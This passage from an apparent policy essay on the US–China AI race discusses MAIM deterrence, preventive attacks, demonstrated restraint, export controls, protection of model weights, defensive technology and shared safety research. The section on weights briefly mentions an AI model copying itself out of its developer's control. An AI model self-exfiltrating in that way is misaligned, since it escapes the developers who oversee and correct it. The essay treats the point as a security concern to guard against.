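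Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying ambiguous evidence about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, since a frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They are right, but a government that announced such a policy would have to prepare attacks in advance and keep deciding whether to launch them, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

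Governments have not openly behaved as MAIM predicts. When Amodei said in September 2026 that AI systems were helping to build their successors, Beijing accused him of fearmongering and did not threaten his data centres. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because covert sabotage may have escaped notice and humans still take part in the research.

People who want the United States to win could not accept MAIM, because it would give Beijing a veto over American success. According to Wildeford and Delaney, they might instead protect and conceal the data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A company that wants to lead carefully could accept MAIM if the red line lay well beyond its current work. Those who want to stop the race are more receptive to threats but want an earlier red line. Abecassis would draw it at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data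 centres, which outsiders can see. Sceptics such as Mueller do not believe in the race, so they have no reason to risk a war over it.

### The risk of a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways AGI might lead to such an attack and judged the probability low. They found a state somewhat more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons, while a state without it would have to act on guesses against a stronger opponent.

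If they are right, winning the race would not end the danger. Aschenbrenner's plan has the United States build a clear lead and then offer China a deal. If China refused and kept developing powerful AI, American leaders would have to decide whether to let it catch up.

According to RAND research quoted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first state's lead will last. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but persuading them of its power could make an attack more likely. Abecassis thinks uncertainty could lead some leaders to assume the worst and others to wait.

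In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. At least one American analyst has since urged Washington to consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China comes close to AGI first. An attack on a nuclear power's own territory would be far more dangerous than Iran's strikes, which is a good reason to think Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is correct.

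### Demonstrated restraint

A country that is ahead in AI could try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They do not call for the United States to stop developing AI or give up its lead.

A simplified version of their model shows why partial reassurance might be enough. Suppose China would lose 1,000 if the United States used superintelligence to destroy its independence, and 200 in a preventive war. China does better to attack if

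*p* × 1,000 > 200,

where *p* is the chance that the United States would otherwise destroy its independence. The threshold is 20%. But for that outcome, a decisive advantage has to be possible, the United States has to get it, and American leaders have to use it. If Chinese officials put these chances at 50%, 60% and 80%, *p* is 24% and they attack. If reassurance lowers the last figure from 80% to 50%, *p* falls to 15% and they do not. The United States would not have to convince them that it was harmless.

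Any promise is hard to make believable. Spending money does not prove good intentions, because a country that secretly planned to dominate the world would spend the same amount to avoid an attack. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be larger than the gain from domination. Damage to its reputation may matter little to a country that no longer needs other countries' cooperation, and even a huge financial penalty may seem small after AI has transformed the economy. American leaders could also change, or could sincerely favour restraint until they had the power to do without it.

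Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures. The last three in the table depend on technology or political conditions that do not yet exist.

| Measure | Main cost to the United States | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomatic assurances | Very little | Weak alone, but helps in negotiating stronger measures |
| Instructions for AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Some research and lost flexibility | Modest, because users can get round them and officials can change them |
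| Chips that block certain dangerous capabilities | Years of development and some lost research | Stronger, but other AI research could still lead to weapons |
| Leaders with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of appointees | Weak alone, because people leave or change |
| Less secrecy about AI weapons programmes | Rivals learn that such weapons may be coming | Modest |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Slower decisions | Modest, and depends on closing loopholes |
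| Valuable assets held by a third party | Loss of the assets if the promise is broken | Potentially strong, if they stay valuable and the United States cannot seize them back |
| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | Fewer military options, and a risk that an enemy tricks them | Strong if rivals can check all the important weapons |
| Automatic damage to American systems after a first strike | Disaster if a false alarm sets it off | Strong in theory, but new systems could avoid it |

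A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as one involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon.

The most interesting suggestion for assets is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the chips would be useful where they are, nobody would have to decide when to return them. But a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to retake the chips, and few presidents would give up control of so much computing power.

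Restraint best suits those who want a careful country to lead the race, because they want China to tolerate an American lead. The Trump administration would probably reject the more demanding measures, and its talk of "global dominance" makes even the easier ones less believable. People who want to stop the race can welcome anything that makes war less likely, but a president's promise would not restrain a superintelligence that the president cannot control. Sceptics of the race could support better oversight of war powers for its own sake.

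### Export controls and guarded models

Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind by limiting its computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The controls rely on a few bottlenecks, above all ASML, the Dutch company that sells the only machines for printing the finest chip patterns. The Dutch government has never let it sell those machines to China.

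A shortage of chips slows a country's AI development but does not stop it, because better methods can make up for fewer chips. Suppose China has a tenth of the computing power it needs to reproduce today's best American model. Better methods would close that gap in about two years at Barnett's slow rate of improvement, or about seven months at his fast rate. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, so a shortage would matter more if AI systems did most research.

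Smuggling weakens the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024. That range is too wide to show how well the controls work, but even 10,000 chips would be a serious leak.

The controls can also worsen the rivalry they are meant to manage. Shortly before the 2022 rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold their country back permanently. Controls also give China less to lose in a war over Taiwan, because it cannot buy the best chips from the factories that a war might destroy.

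Armstrong's race model illustrates the tradeoff. If controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, the United States can be more careful. But if they also raise Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.7, the American safety level falls from 0.5 to about 0.43.

A chip ban achieves little if a rival can steal the trained model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024, RAND researchers counted 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. Companies can keep fewer copies, restrict who has access and limit how fast data leaves their networks. A thief would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second, but 116 days at a hundredth of that speed. These measures do not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

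Protecting model weights is easier to justify than restricting chips, since it also keeps models away from terrorists and makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control, but it could still frighten a rival. Wildeford and Delaney list theft among the reasons that no country may get far ahead. One defender of MAIM, replying to their article, called theft a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. If China could no longer steal American models, it would lose one way of catching up without a war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Still, it would be strange to leave a dangerous model poorly guarded to reassure Beijing, because criminals could steal it too.

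Aschenbrenner and Amodei both support strict chip controls and better security. The Trump administration also supports better security but has given up some of the chip controls to pursue other goals. The controls have mixed appeal for people who want to stop the race. The records that officials use to track chips could later help to enforce a treaty, but for now the controls slow only one country in the race and antagonise it, and a treaty would need that country's signature. Mueller objects to dividing a global industry by nationality, though he and other sceptics could accept ordinary protection against theft.

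### Building defences first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version called "defensive accelerationism". He wanted rapid progress in fields such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air, partly because they protect people without giving anyone more power over others.

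Defences can work without anyone knowing who will attack. Suppose 100 people catch a new virus and each infects 1.6 others on average. In the tenth round of infection, about 11,000 people catch it. If better ventilation and air filters halve the number of people each person infects, only about 11 people catch it in that round. These measures help whether the virus came from a terrorist using an AI assistant, a laboratory accident or an animal.

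Mazarr's alternative to MAIM centres on this kind of resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep up with it, and strengthen its own infrastructure, disaster recovery and control of AI. He also proposes dispersing, concealing and defending data centres so that no attacker could expect to disable them all. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. A RAND paper from July 2026 adds an economic motive, finding that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with its accidents.

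Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields. If that is right, societies will have time to repair weaknesses as they appear, and no single advance will let one country disarm its rival. But if AI research suddenly speeds up 50-fold, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, defenders could fall behind within weeks. Air filters and secure software would still help against particular attacks, but nobody knows how to defend a society against an opponent that can find weaknesses faster than people can understand them.

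Some defences also make other measures harder. Dispersing chips to survive an attack, for example, could ruin the prospects for a treaty that inspectors can enforce. Defences can also reassure or frighten rivals. Protecting missile submarines from AI-assisted tracking reassures both sides that they could retaliate. A shield that stopped every enemy missile would take away the other side's ability to retaliate, a danger the United States and the Soviet Union recognised in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

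Better cybersecurity is the easiest of the measures for people in all four positions to accept. Trump's June order already gives selected partners early access to powerful models so that they can repair critical systems. Amodei wants defenders to have time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. People who want to stop the race can support it too, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

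### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries, including rivals. American and Chinese scientists already meet privately, and in Singapore in 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a list of research priorities.

The main worry is that safety research can also make AI more capable, as training on human feedback did. In 2022 Anthropic researchers studied the parts of a language model that recognise and continue patterns, to understand how such models work. Later that year a Stanford team used a test based on that research to design a faster kind of model. An alignment method that makes AI reliably obey its owner could also help a dictator.

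An example with the values from the case for stopping (100 for winning, −200 for a rival's victory and −1,000 for loss of control) suggests when sharing is still worthwhile. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence first, and its rival has a 20% chance. The rival has a 40% chance of being first. The expected value of keeping its research secret is

0.6 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000) + 0.4 × (−0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,000) = −150.

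Suppose sharing cuts the rival's chance of losing control from 20% to 10% but raises its chance of being first to 45%. The expected value improves to about −132. Sharing remains the better choice unless it raises the rival's chance of being first above about 52%. A method that makes AI much safer and speeds up its development only slightly is worth sharing, even with an enemy, but a general improvement in training may not be.

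Governments can start with the kinds of research that reveal least about how to build better models. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared safety protocols to be among the most suitable. Governments could also share accident reports through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. Tests for dangerous abilities need more care. A government can share the finding that a model helped novices make a pathogen without sharing the test questions and answers, which would themselves help novices make one.

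Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety methods, although he would want to withhold anything that helped China catch up. Bessent's offer in September showed that the Trump administration could accept exchanges about common threats. Sceptics of the race see such exchanges as ordinary scientific cooperation, and would probably worry more about officials restricting them than about China learning too much. Those who want to stop the race have the most mixed feelings. They want every developer to know how to avoid a disaster, but a method that works on today's models could persuade a government that it is safe to build far more powerful ones.
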